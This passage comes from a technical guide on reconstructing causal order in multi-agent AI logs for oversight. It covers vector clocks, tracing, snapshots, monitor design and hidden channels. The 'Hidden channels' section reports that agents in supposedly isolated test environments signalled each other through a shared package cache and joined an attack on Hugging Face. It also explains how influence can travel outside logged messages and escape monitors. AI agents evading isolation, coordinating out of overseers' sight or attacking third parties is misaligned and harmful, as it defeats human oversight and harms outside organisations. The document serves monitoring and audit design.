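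Bollig proved that the entries always equal the true counts of events in the causal past, including the current event, and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Messages may arrive out of order. A later message from the same sender has entries at least as large as an earlier one's, so an old message that arrives late cannot lower any count. Bollig's framework, ZipperGen, also attaches clocks to the control messages that tell agents which branch of a workflow to follow. A log that left out these messages would miss real influences. The agents themselves use the clocks to test conditions on their causal past before acting.

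The rules use a fixed list only for convenience. When sub-agents come and go, each process can instead store pairs of an identifier and a count, and treat a missing pair as zero. The merge's timestamp becomes {(O, 1), (T, 2), (C, 2)}, and other processes add a pair for a new sub-agent when they first hear from it. According to the Rutgers notes, the storage systems Amazon Dynamo and Riak use this form.

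The software around the model should do all of this counting. The model doesn't need the lists, which would take up room in its context, and if an agent could write its own counters, it could enter false values.

### Parent links and traces

Many operators already have part of a causal record because they use distributed tracing, which follows a request through a series of services. Each piece of work is recorded as a span, with a start time, an end time and an identifier. Every span except the first also includes the identifier of its parent, usually the span that started it. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header that carries the identifiers of the trace and the parent span from one service to the next. The header is 55 characters long in the current format, however many agents take part. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability* recommends Trace Context for tracing agents,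 and a companion standard, W3C Baggage, for carrying the identities of the agent and of the user who delegated authority to it.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool, with fields for identifiers such as the agent ID and conversation ID. These conventions are still changing. The page for the project's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that they have moved to their own repository.

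Wang (2026) dates the move to June 2026 in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the site of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models. Wang says that on 21 August the repository had no official release and the conventions were still labelled "Development". They now cover planning, memory operations and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. A team that adopts them should store the version with each log, or later readers may misread the fields.

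The conventions make it optional to record the text of the model's input, which is reasonable because prompts often contain private data. But without that text, a trace may show that a message reached an agent but not whether the model had read it. A designer can solve this by logging the identifiers of the messages in each model input, without their text.

The main limitation of parent links is that each span has only one parent, so the trace is a tree, while agents often combine several inputs. For example, C's receipt of the failure report follows both from C's own previous step and from T's message. OpenTelemetry allows a span to carry links to additional spans, but someone has to write the instrumentation that adds them. Spans can also be too coarse. If a single span covers all of C's work from receiving "passed" to receiving the failure report, its parent link cannot show whether the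 merge came before or after the report arrived, and the reader has to compare timestamps again.

Losing records does more damage to a trace than to a log with vector clocks. If the collector loses T's records, nobody can follow the parent links from the merge back to O. In a log with vector clocks, a reader can still establish that o1 → c2 by comparing their vectors, even if every record between them is missing.

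Schwarz and Mattern describe a method by Fowler and Zwaenepoel that has little more overhead than a parent link and can record several causes for an event. Each message carries only the sender's own event number, and the receiver keeps a list of the latest event it has heard of directly from each process. At the merge, C's list is (0, 2, 2), with a zero for O because O never wrote to C. A reader follows the middle entry to T's second event, whose list is (1, 2, 0), and combines the two lists to recover the full vector, (1, 2, 2).

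Recovering vectors this way requires the records of the events along the path, so it works best after the run is over. An agent deciding whether to merge, or a live monitor, would not have the full causal past. Schwarz and Mattern recommend reconstruction where events are rare and each needs a large record anyway. Agent logs often fit that description, since steps are seconds apart and each record contains pages of text. For an operator who only investigates afterwards, one sender identifier and one number per message are enough.

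### Smaller clocks

An agent or monitor that needs the causal past during the run may not be able to use a shorter list. Bernadette Charron-Bost proved that for any number of processes N, some runs have a causal order that lists compared entry by entry can capture only if they have N entries. Schwarz and Mattern point out that a more sophisticated comparison could conceivably need less information, though they think this unlikely.

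A process can still send less than the whole list. In a method by Singhal and Kshemkalyani, it sends only the entries that changed since its last message to the same recipient. T's first message to C would carry its counts for O and T, and the failure report would carry only T's new count of 3. This saves the most data when there are many processes and few of them exchange messages. Unlike full vectors, though, the method requires messages between any two processes to arrive in the order sent.

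The compressed lists do not always show whether one message depends on another. Schwarz and Mattern draw two runs in which a process receives two messages. The compressed timestamps are the same in both runs, but the second message depends on the first in only one of them. An agent that received contradictory instructions from two others could not tell from the timestamps alone whether the second sender had known of the first instruction. The receiver can work out the full lists, but only with extra bookkeeping.

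Version numbers are simpler still. *Token Coherence* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents' copies of shared documents up to date, has a central authority give each write an increasing version number. These numbers order the writes to one document, but they don't record that version 7 of some code was written to fit version 3 of a specification. The paper says that such dependencies may require full vector clocks, which its design supports but does not require by default.

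Approximate clocks, such as plausible clocks and Bloom clocks, have a smaller or fixed size but sometimes give wrong answers. Both can report that one event happened before another when the two were concurrent, but neither reports ordered events as concurrent. An investigator can therefore use them to rule out influence but should not use them to establish it. With an approximate clock, the failure report might wrongly appear in the merge's causal past, and C would take the blame for ignoring a warning it never received.

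### What the metadata costs

Bollig measured the combined overhead of full vector clocks and the data agents need for checking conditions in ZipperGen. In a code-review workflow with four agents, each event took between 0.047 and 0.072 milliseconds to process, and each message carried 1.2 KB of extra data. If an agent takes two seconds over a step, the processing time is negligible. The timings leave out encoding, sending and storing the data, so the full overhead would be somewhat higher.

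Bollig also ran a synthetic test in which increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the extra data per message from 1.1 to 17.0 KB and the time to process a receipt from 0.15 to 0.56 milliseconds. Clocks alone would add less data and take less time, because for each agent, a message in this test carried 31 truth values for parts of the condition under test and four stored variables as well as a counter. A list of 32 short names and counters would fit in less than 1 KB. In another of Bollig's tests, with eight agents throughout, lengthening the condition from 4 clauses to 64 accounted for most of the rise in data from 1.9 to 14.1 KB.

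The number of processes is more likely to cause trouble than the number of agents. A run that starts a thousand sub-agents, or gives a thousand parallel calls their own entries, could end up with a thousand counters on every message. The Rutgers notes recommend vector clocks for dozens to hundreds of processes. They add that a machine in a cluster of 10,000 might need entries for only the 50 it has recently communicated with. Agents that all report to one orchestrator will not get that saving, because the orchestrator receives messages from all of them and sends on its full vector. In that case, it makes sense to put a sender identifier and event number on every message, and reserve full vectors for the agents that must check their causal past before they act.

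## Merging the logs and reading the order from outside

Once every message carries a sender identifier and an event number, a monitor can rebuild the happened-before relation from logs that agents, tools and users' applications wrote separately. The result is a graph, with events as points and arrows from causes to effects.

### Building the graph

The monitor needs four steps:

1. Group the records by process and sort each group by event number.
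2. Match each receipt to its sending, using the identifiers on the message.
3. Draw an arrow from each event to the next one in its process, and from each sending to its receipt.
4. Check the graph for errors.

A path of arrows from a to b then means a → b, and the monitor leaves two events unordered if no path connects them.

The log also needs a process for any user who gives approvals. The approval page can log a receive event when it displays something to the user and a send event when the user clicks. The log should not count an email as received until the user opens it, just as it should not count a message still waiting in an agent's queue.

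Step 4 uses three checks from Bollig's formal model: every receipt has exactly one matching sending, every sending has at most one receipt, and the graph contains no loops. A sending without a receipt is normal because the message may still be in transit, but a receipt without a sending suggests a lost record or a wrong identifier. A loop would mean that an event happened before itself, an error that a reused identifier can cause. Because each sending can match only one receipt, a message to five agents needs five identifiers, such as the event number plus each recipient's name.

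Many agent logs lack the data for step 2. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) review 90 studies and treat logging messages between agents as separate from logging model and tool calls. They conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence. A log can describe every call and still not show what one agent told another.

In Foldvik's scheme, each sub-agent builds its own trace, and the parent agent attaches the finished trace to the event that started the sub-agent. Each event has only one parent event, so nothing connects the sub-agent's work to what the parent agent did next. Foldvik justifies this by saying that the parent agent cannot know which of the sub-agent's internal events influenced it. Under Lamport's rules it doesn't need to know, because the result is a message, and everything the sub-agent did before sending it happened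 before the parent agent received it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each arrow in a graph of an agent's run with the kind of relation it represents, and points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. So the path from T's "passed" to C's merge does not show that the test result was a good reason to merge.

### One graph, several sequences

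Most log viewers display a list, so someone has to flatten the graph. Any list that puts causes before their effects is valid. The seven events of the merge example have 5,040 possible arrangements, and the happened-before relation permits three of them. Events o1, t1 and t2 must come first and c3 must come last, but the failure report, t3, can go in any of three places:

- o1, t1, t2, **t3**, c1, c2, c3
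- o1, t1, t2, c1, **t3**, c2, c3
- o1, t1, t2, c1, c2, **t3**, c3

Lamport clocks give the first or second list, depending on the tie-breaking rule, but never the third, which is equally valid. Schwarz and Mattern say that without a global clock, no valid sequence reflects reality better than another, and that the causal order is exactly what all valid sequences share.

A monitor should therefore accept a conclusion about order only if it holds in every valid sequence. "T sent 'passed' before C merged" holds in all three. "T found the failure before C merged" holds in only two, so the graph does not establish it.

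Checking every sequence soon becomes impractical. Two agents that take ten steps each without communicating have 184,756 valid sequences, and three such agents have more than five trillion. The monitor should look for paths in the graph instead.

A live monitor also has to handle records that arrive late. Schwarz and Mattern's rule for this uses vector clocks. The monitor counts the events it has accepted from each process. It accepts a new event only if it has already accepted all earlier events from the same process and, for every other process, at least as many events as the new event's vector shows.

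Suppose a batching delay holds up T's records, and the monitor has accepted only o1 when C's record of c1 arrives with the vector (1, 2, 1). The vector shows that c1 depends on two events from T. The monitor has neither, so it holds back c1 and the merge behind it. When t1 and t2 arrive, it accepts c1 and then c2, without waiting for t3. But one lost record blocks every later event that depends on it, so the monitor needs a time limit after which it reports a gap.

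### Consistent cuts

An operator may want to know the state of the whole system at one moment, for instance before pausing it. Without a shared clock, the nearest substitute is a consistent cut, a set of events that contains every cause of each event in it.

Suppose the operator asks T for its state just after t1 and asks C just after c1. Together with o1, their answers give the set {o1, t1, c1}, in which C has received "passed" but T has not sent it. This cut is inconsistent, and a reader might suspect that somebody forged the test result. If the operator asks T after t3 instead, the set is {o1, t1, t2, t3, c1}, which is consistent. T has found the failure, C has received "passed", and the failure report is in transit. A consistent cut must include the sending of every message received in it, but some of the messages sent may not have arrived yet.

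Vector clocks make the check simple. A cut can be written as the number of events it includes from O, T and C, and it is consistent if no event in it has a vector with a larger entry in any position. The first cut is (1, 1, 1), but it includes c1, whose vector (1, 2, 1) shows that two events from T happened before c1, so the cut is inconsistent. The second cut is (1, 3, 1), and none of its events has a larger entry, so it is consistent. There are 32 ways to choose where to stop the three processes, and only ten of them give a consistent cut.

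Each of the three valid sequences passes through eight of those ten cuts. Two observers of the same run can therefore disagree about whether the system was ever in a particular state, even if neither made a mistake. Schwarz and Mattern adopt two terms from Cooper and Marzullo. A condition "possibly" held if it is true at some point in at least one valid sequence, and "definitely" held if it is true at some point in each of them.

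In the example, the system was possibly in a state where T had found the failure and C had not yet merged. It was definitely in a state where C had merged and the failure report was still in transit. Schwarz and Mattern suggest using "possibly" to detect violations, such as two traffic lights showing green at once, because the events could happen to occur in an order that hides the fault. With N processes and up to K events in each, the general search can require examining on the order of K to the power N cuts.

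### The Chandy-Lamport snapshot

A log with vector clocks is enough to identify a consistent cut, but restarting a system also requires the contents of each agent's context, each data store and each undelivered message. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives an algorithm that collects all this while the system keeps running. It assumes that processes send messages over one-way channels, which deliver every message without errors, in the order sent and after a finite delay. The algorithm adds a special message, the marker, which doesn't affect the processes' ordinary work.

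1. A process starts the snapshot by recording its own state. It then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels, before any further message on that channel.
2. A process that receives its first marker, and has not yet recorded its state, does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers on its own outgoing channels in the same way.
3. If a marker reaches a process that has already recorded its state, the process records the contents of that channel. These are the messages that arrived on it after the process recorded its state and before the marker.
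4. When every process has recorded its state and received a marker on every incoming channel, a collector puts the pieces together.

Several processes may start the same snapshot, but every other process must be reachable through channels from at least one of them. The markers keep the cut consistent, which means it never includes the receipt of a message without its sending. If T sends a message after recording its state, the marker reaches C first, so C has recorded its own state before that message arrives.

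Suppose O starts a snapshot after o1, and its marker reaches T just after t2. T records that it has sent "passed" and sends a marker to C. T then finds the failure and sends the report. C merges one second later, and T's marker reaches C one second after that, ahead of the report. C then records its state, and the snapshot shows a merged patch, a tester that has found no failure, and no messages in transit.

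The system was never in that state, because T found the failure before C merged. Chandy and Lamport prove the weaker result that the system could have reached the recorded state from its state when the algorithm started, and could have gone from there to its state when the algorithm ended. Their proof reorders the run so that every event that happened before its own process recorded its state comes ahead of every event that happened after its own process did. It does this by swapping neighbouring events that could not have affected each other, so the processes behave exactly as before. In the example, moving t3 to after c2 is enough, and this gives the third valid sequence.

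Such a snapshot is reliable for stable properties, which remain true once they become true. Examples are deadlock and "all agents have finished and no messages are in transit." If the snapshot shows a stable property, the property holds when the algorithm ends. If the snapshot doesn't show it, the property did not hold when the algorithm started, but may have become true since. "C has merged and T knows of no failure" is not stable, so a snapshot that shows it should not be taken as evidence that it was ever true.

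The algorithm's assumptions do not hold in every system. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) objects that clusters for training AI models can deliver messages out of order, and that the algorithm does not tolerate failed components. According to *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025), variants exist for channels that reorder messages, but each process must still record its state in a single step, and a database cannot commit transactions during that step. Recording state in a single step is easier for an agent, because its software can copy the context between model calls. The algorithm also assumes that every process reports its state honestly.

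It may be impossible to put two correct snapshots of the same run in order. For example, one could contain T's failure report but not the merge, while the other contains the merge but not the report. *Complete CALM* (2026) shows that stricter snapshots, based on a single total order, would prevent this, but that no system can guarantee them and also keep responding to requests during a network partition. An operator comparing snapshots from two monitors should therefore not assume that one is earlier.

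### Was the approval complete before the deletion began?

Messages are sent and received at single moments, but many oversight questions are about operations that take time. Suppose one agent runs an approval procedure, another deletes a customer's files, and an investigator wants to know whether the approval finished before the deletion began. Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026), in *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, prove that no monitor working from the edges of operations can always answer correctly.

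The investigator's question is about real-time precedence, which means that one operation ended before the other started. Happened-before describes information flow instead. An earlier operation need not have influenced a later one, and information can flow out of an operation before it is complete. For example, the deleting agent may read "approved" from a shared record while the approval is still waiting for a second reviewer to sign. Vector clocks can show that the information flowed, but not whether the approval was complete.

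A monitor can try to determine the order of operations by writing log entries around each one. In Rodríguez and colleagues' model, an operation starts and ends when control passes between a process and its caller. Writing a log entry is a separate step in shared memory, so it always happens slightly before or after the start or end it is meant to mark.

The proof uses that gap. Suppose the monitor writes an entry just before each operation starts and another just after it ends. The deletion's start entry appears at 11 ms and the approval's end entry at 13 ms. In one run, the approval ends at 11.5 ms, before the deletion starts at 12.5 ms. In another, the deletion starts at 11.5 ms, before the approval ends at 12.5 ms. The log is identical in both runs, so the monitor must give the same answer for both, and it will be wrong about one of them. Rodríguez and colleagues show that such a pair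 of runs exists for any monitor, because nothing limits how slowly one process runs relative to another. Their proof holds even if the monitor's log lists all its entries in perfect real-time order.

The designer can still choose which mistake the monitor makes, by choosing where to write the entries. If the entries lie outside the operations, and the approval's end entry comes before the deletion's start entry, the order must have been:

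approval ends → its end entry → deletion's start entry → deletion starts

The approval was therefore complete, and the monitor never reports a false precedence. If the entries lie inside the operations and the approval really did finish first, the order must have been:

approval's end entry → approval ends → deletion starts → its start entry

The monitor will therefore never miss a true precedence, although it may report a false one.

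| Where the monitor writes entries | If the log shows the approval finishing first | If the log does not show this |
|---|---|---|
| Outside: before the start and after the end | It did finish first | It may have finished first |
| Inside: after the start and before the end | It may not have finished first | It did not finish first |
| On the same side of both: always before, or always after | It may not have finished first | It may have finished first |

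An operator who wants proof of approval for every deletion should use outside entries. Inside entries are better evidence against an agent accused of deleting too early, because if they do not show the approval finishing first, it did not finish first. A monitor that writes both kinds can report "yes", "no" or "unknown" on whether the approval finished first. The theorem implies that no design can eliminate the "unknown" cases.

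A better way of numbering the entries does not change these guarantees. Rodríguez and colleagues compared a central counter, a counter split among the processes, and a method that reads every process's record in turn. With outside entries, all three methods can miss true precedences, but none reports a false one.

When a monitor reads each record in turn, forcing its answers into a single list can produce a contradiction. In one example, operations A and C both finish before B and D start. The monitor reports that A preceded B and that C preceded D, but misses that A preceded D and that C preceded B. A single list would have to treat each missed precedence as the opposite order. A would then end before B starts, B would start before C ends, C would end before D starts, and D would start before A ends, which is impossible. A monitor should therefore record a missing precedence as "not shown"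 and never as the reverse order.

Some existing logging tools use wrappers in the agent's own software, and others intercept traffic at a gateway between agents and the tools they call. A gateway's entries fall between the start and end of the agent's call, but before or after the tool's operation. Before relying on these entries, an investigator has to decide whether "the deletion" means the agent's call or the work done by the database.

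### From shared memory to messages

The theorem covers processes that share memory, but most agents on different machines exchange messages. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that distributed tracing has the same problem, since systems such as Google's Dapper record only the entry and exit points of service calls, but they do not prove the theorem for messages. Landers and Kramer supply part of that proof by showing that two runs can have the same message graph while their concurrent operations occur at different real times. Even a complete graph is therefore not enough to determine real-time precedence.

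The placement argument carries over because it depends only on the order of four moments. It is harder to get a log whose entries are in real-time order when the agents run on different machines. One solution is a central log server, with each entry taking effect when the server stores it. The deleting agent's software must then wait for the server to confirm the start entry before it begins the deletion. Otherwise, the deletion may start before the server has stored the entry, and the entry is then no longer outside the operation. Waiting takes one round trip, which is short compared with most agents' steps.

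Designers can often avoid the question by withholding the information needed for the next step until the current one is complete. If the approval service issues a code as its last step, and the database rejects any deletion without that code, every deletion has a finished approval in its causal past. The investigator then needs only the message graph to establish the order.

### What a log must keep

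An investigator can use the graph only if its links still exist. Suppose an approval and a deletion are connected only through a ticketing system. In one history, the approval creates a ticket, which leads to the deletion. In another, the agent deletes the files, the deletion creates a ticket, and a user then approves the deletion. If the operator discards the ticket's record and every reference to it, both histories leave the same log.

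Landers and Kramer prove that, in message-passing systems in general, no algorithm can guarantee to recover the order of two events if every causal path between them runs through a third event whose links the system discards. They acknowledge that database engineers already knew this from experience. A surviving reference in the deletion's record would show that the deletion followed a ticket, but not that the approval came before the ticket. Full vector clocks would still show the order if the operator kept the vectors.

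Landers and Kramer also prove that a system that orders events from its stored data alone, without reading a synchronised clock, can detect every case where a log lists an effect before its cause only if it has kept the causal links. Those links would also have let it order the events correctly in the first place. Without them, the stored data would be the same whether a suspicious pair of entries was a cause and its effect in the wrong order or two concurrent events whose order is harmless.

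The theorem does not cover logs sorted by synchronised clocks, since accurate clocks can give a correct order without any links. But if a clock goes wrong, a log without links contains nothing to check the order against. A team that saves only a timeline sorted by timestamp therefore cannot audit it later for inversions. Keeping a sample of the links would let the team catch only some errors.

It is more important to retain the links between events than the text. An operator can delete prompts and tool outputs early, for privacy or to save space, and keep the identifiers, event numbers and vectors for as long as anyone might question the events. Every process also needs to keep its links for the same length of time. If an operator keeps agent logs for a year but message queue logs for a week, the paths that run through the queues may disappear after a week.

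Exports can do the same damage. Landers and Kramer show that a copy preserves only the links that the copying program read, and that nobody can restore the rest once the source is gone. A spreadsheet of agent actions sorted by time may look complete even if links are missing, so the operator should check that the copy contains them before deleting the original log.

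## Catching influence that travels outside the recorded messages

Even a log that keeps all its links shows only the influence that passed through logged messages. Lamport illustrates the problem with a telephone call. A person issues request A on one computer in a network, then phones a friend in another city, who issues request B on a second computer. The system may still put B before A. If the first computer's Lamport clock reads 40 and the second's reads 12, A gets the number 41 and B gets 13.

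Lamport calls this anomalous behaviour. The users know that A came first, because A led to the call and the call led to B. But the call was not a message in the system, so the system's records show A and B as concurrent, and a total order can place either one first.

No algorithm that uses only the system's own events can prevent this. In a second possible run, the friend issues B first and then phones to prompt A. The computers exchange no messages in either run, so the system's events are the same in both. Any such algorithm will therefore produce the same order for both runs and get one of them wrong. An algorithm can avoid this error only by relating the system's events to something outside the system, and Lamport gives two ways to do this.

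### Hidden channels between AI agents

A hidden channel is a way for one agent to influence another that the log does not record. Cheriton and Skeen (1993), in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, give an example from a factory. One copy of a control program handles a request to start processing a batch, and another copy handles a request to stop. They update a shared database in that order and then announce the results. The announcements don't include the order of the database updates, so another program may receive "stop" before "start" and treat the batch as running.

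In the second example, the channel is a fire. A furnace controller reports a fire, a monitor reports that the fire is out, and the controller reports a second fire. If "fire out" reaches another program last, that program will treat the fire as out while the second one is still burning.

AI agents have many such routes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as ways for agents to coordinate without sending messages. Others are less obvious:

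| Route | How influence can pass | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or repository | One agent edits it and another reads the new version | The version each agent wrote or read |
| Market price | One agent's purchases raise the price of computing time, and another postpones a job | Each purchase and each price an agent saw, in the market's own order |
| Shared rate limit | One agent uses up a quota of calls, and another's call fails | The order in which the service accepted and refused calls |
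| Person | A user reads one agent's report and passes the news to another agent | The identifier of the report, attached to the user's message |

In the merge example, suppose T also posts the failure on the project's issue tracker as part of t3, and C reads the tracker before merging. If the log leaves out the tracker, t3 and c2 keep their vectors of (1, 3, 0) and (1, 2, 2). They still look concurrent, so an investigator would wrongly clear C of ignoring the failure.

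Agents can also find channels that nobody intended. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared package cache as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

Abrahamsson and colleagues also produced a small hidden channel in the laboratory. They gave each of four agents an arithmetic task and access to a shared data store, which the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace. No prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, so neither could find the answer alone. With OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, both gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. They never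 did when each agent had a private store with the same interface.

The agents don't seem to have been trying to signal, since they wrote down their halves in all 50 runs whether or not anyone else could see the store. The channel depended on whether they looked at the store again. When the researchers removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1. A routine change to a prompt can open or close a hidden channel.

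### Acting alike without contact

Two agents may also behave alike because of a common cause, an earlier event that influenced both of them, even though neither influenced the other. A log that shows their actions as concurrent is correct in that case, but it would be wrong if one agent had influenced the other through a hidden channel.

A shared model is one common cause. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models make very similar choices even without an incentive to match each other. A shared input can have a stronger effect. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested groups of four separate model calls, each deciding whether to participate in a task, with a target of one-third participating. When all four received the same random identifier,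 91% of groups using GPT-6 Sol and 88% using Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the calls had chosen independently, 19% and 22% of groups would have been unanimous.

The models tended to treat the identifier as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of its range. Even distinct identifiers can have a common cause, such as the time they were created. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents distinct identifiers created in the same millisecond, the identifiers all began with the same digits, and over 90% of the agents participated.

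An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. Abrahamsson and colleagues cut the channel but kept the prompts the same, and the joint success disappeared. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own random identifier, and the results came close to those of independent choice.

An investigator with only a log of past events may be unable to separate them. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) studied agents from an OpenAI evaluation that wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki between May and July 2026. Within a day, the agents settled on common formats for coordinating. The first archive contained only what they wrote, under 3,103 names. The wiki's request log later showed 7,254 names, 2,578 of which had never saved a page or opened one for editing.

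Even the request log did not establish how the formats spread. Lütje looked at newcomers whose first page did not use a coordination marker. Of those who later adopted one, 40.2% had previously requested other pages that contained markers, compared with 31.7% of those who did not adopt one. Lütje first took this as evidence that agents had copied the markers from each other, but withdrew the claim because similar agents might choose both the same pages and the same formats. A request also doesn't prove that the page arrived or that the agent used it. Lütje recommends logging reads and outcomes in test environments.

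Logging common causes also helps. If each agent's record includes its model version, its prompt version and any identifiers it shares with other agents, a reader can see what two similar actions had in common. Timestamps don't show this, so when two agents respond to the same prompt a second apart, the later response looks like a copy of the earlier one on a timeline.

### Carrying the order along the outside route

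Lamport's first remedy is to bring the missing information into the system. The person who issues request A gets its timestamp, 41, and reads it to the friend over the phone. The friend then asks for a later timestamp for request B, which gets 42. Lamport points out that this makes the users responsible for avoiding the anomaly.

Agents' software can do the same without relying on anyone's memory. If T's post on the issue tracker carries the vector (1, 3, 0), C's software can treat reading it as receiving a message. The read gets the vector (1, 3, 2) and the merge becomes (1, 3, 3), so the log correctly shows that the failure happened before the merge. Influence can still go unrecorded when people relay the news. An approval page can include a box for users to enter the report they are acting on, but some will leave it empty.

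The other way to bring in the information is to log the outside resource as a process, like a memory store. Cheriton and Skeen recommend putting version numbers on the shared data. If each announcement in the factory included the version number of the batch's record, a recipient could tell that "stop" came after "start" even if they arrived in the opposite order. Many wikis and code repositories already number or label their versions, so a gateway between the agents and the web only has to log which version each agent read or wrote. Where a page has no version number, the gateway can log a hash, a short code calculated from the page's content. Matching hashes show that two agents handled the same text, but they don't show which agent wrote it first.

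Where the operator controls the stores, Abrahamsson and colleagues advise giving each agent its own store unless sharing is intended, keeping agents' entry names separate in shared stores, and logging the author of every entry. A record of who read whose entry still doesn't show whether the entry influenced the reader. In one run, two agents with different tasks both saved a result as "eighth_term", and the second agent's result overwrote the first's. The first agent read back 77, noted that it was wrong, and submitted its own answer of 52.

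All these measures require the designer to know about the route. Cheriton and Skeen warn that it is very difficult to guarantee that a system has no hidden channels.

### The Strong Clock Condition

Lamport's second remedy works even for routes that nobody has thought of, because all influence takes time to travel. The notation a ⇒ b means that a could have influenced b by some route, inside or outside the system. The Strong Clock Condition requires a to have a lower clock value than b whenever a ⇒ b, for any two events a and b in the system. Lamport clocks guarantee this only when a → b, so they can put events linked by the telephone call in the wrong order.

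Lamport notes that physical clocks running independently can satisfy the stronger condition if they agree closely enough. If event b's timestamp is not later than event a's, the condition guarantees that a did not influence b through any channel. A later timestamp does not show whether a influenced b.

How closely the clocks must agree depends on three quantities:

- **e** is the largest difference between any two clocks at the same moment.
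- **k** is the largest error in a clock's rate. A clock with k = 0.000001 gains or loses at most one microsecond per second.
- **m** is the shortest time in which an event in one process can influence an event in another.

Suppose an event at T influences an event at C. In the worst case, C's clock is e behind T's when T's event occurs. At least m seconds then pass before C's event, and C's clock advances by at least (1 − k)m in that time. C's timestamp is therefore later than T's by more than (1 − k)m − e. To be sure that the effect has the later timestamp, we need this quantity to be at least zero, which gives Lamport's requirement:

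e/(1 − k) ≤ m

The argument assumes that nobody sets a clock back and that timestamps follow the order of events within each process and across ordinary messages. Hybrid clocks ensure the second condition by combining physical time with a counter.

Since k is tiny, the requirement is essentially that the clocks differ by no more than m. The safest value for m is the time light takes to travel between the two processes. The clocks can then differ by up to 13.3 ms for sites 4,000 km apart, 0.33 ms for sites 100 km apart, and only 10 nanoseconds for machines 3 m apart.

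### How closely messages can synchronise clocks

Lamport also shows how processes can keep their clocks synchronized using only messages. Each message carries the sender's clock reading. The receiver adds the shortest time the message could have taken and, if the result is later than its own clock, moves its clock forward to match. The clocks therefore follow whichever is furthest ahead and never move back.

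According to Lamport's synchronisation theorem, the largest difference between any two clocks is then approximately

e ≈ d(2kt + x)

where k is the rate error as before, and

- **d** is the network's diameter, the largest number of links a message needs to get from any process to any other by the shortest path.
- **t** is the longest time that passes before a process sends another message over a given link.
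- **x** is the unpredictable part of a message's delay, meaning the most by which it can exceed the known minimum.

In Lamport's theorem, the fastest clock's reading can take about dt seconds to reach every process. Over that period, a fast clock can gain kdt and a slow one can lose kdt, which puts them 2kdt apart. Each of the d links can add a further x, because the receiver allows only for the minimum delay. The bound applies once the system has run for about dt seconds, provided that a path of links connects every process to every other and delays are short compared with t.

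With d = 2, k = 0.000001, t = 10 seconds and x = 1 ms, the clocks differ by at most about 2.04 ms. That difference is small enough for the sites 4,000 km apart but much too large for the other two cases. At 100 km, an effect could carry a timestamp 1.7 ms earlier than its cause.

At 4,000 km, the clocks are somewhat more accurate than the light-cone test needs. An effect's timestamp must be at least 11.3 ms later than its cause's, so if the log shows T's failure only 5 ms before C's merge, the test rules out the failure as a cause of the merge.

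Nearly all the error comes from x. Sending messages every second instead of every ten seconds would reduce the error only from 2.04 to about 2.00 ms. The value of k is the one Lamport gives for typical crystal clocks. Using the Cambridge notes' figure of 50 parts per million instead would increase the error to 4 ms, which is still small enough for the first case. To meet the 0.33 ms limit with the original k, x would have to fall to about 0.15 ms.

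### What clocks achieve today

NTP takes half of each round trip as the one-way delay, so if a request takes 6 ms and the reply takes 2 ms, it sets the clock wrong by 2 ms. *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026) gives NTP's typical accuracy over long distances as 1–10 ms. Two clocks that are each 10 ms out in opposite directions differ by 20 ms, so even the sites 4,000 km apart need NTP to be more accurate than that. An attacker who can delay the packets can make the error larger, even if the packets are authenticated.

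Local networks do better, though not always by much. *Automated Testbed for Repeatable Evaluation of Ultra-Wideband Localization Performance* (2026) reports that 95% of the clock differences between nodes were 1.6 ms or less in a test of NTP over local Wi-Fi. The other 5% matter because Lamport's inequality concerns the worst case.

For sites 100 km apart, the operator can install a satellite receiver at each. *Improving Network Clock Synchronization by Marking Congestion* (2026) reports that the best reference clocks of this kind are accurate to within 40 to 100 nanoseconds. Two of them would differ by at most 200 nanoseconds, which leaves most of the 0.33 ms for errors in sending the time to the servers. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which uses timestamps taken by network hardware, can send the time to within 10 nanoseconds on a local network with dedicated equipment.

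The 3 m case is at the limit of current technology. *Firefly* (Dalal and Li, 2026) reports that Google's system keeps the clocks on a data centre's network cards within 10 nanoseconds of each other, and says that the system can be used to order log entries from different machines. *SyncWise* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a maximum error of 9 nanoseconds for its method in simulations. This was 39.9% of Firefly's, which implies a maximum of about 23 nanoseconds for Firefly. The paper also proves a limit of 15 nanoseconds on SyncWise's error, using a formula much like Lamport's, with one term for drift since the last synchronisation and another for the noise on each link.

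These figures are for network hardware, and software that writes a log entry adds its own error. In *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure*, Elbakoury and Sharma (2026) allow 6.8 microseconds of error for timestamps taken by a computer's main processor in their proposed design, enough time for light to travel about 2 km. They also point out that an NTP timestamp doesn't indicate how wrong it might be. Interval clocks provide this information by giving a range of possible times.

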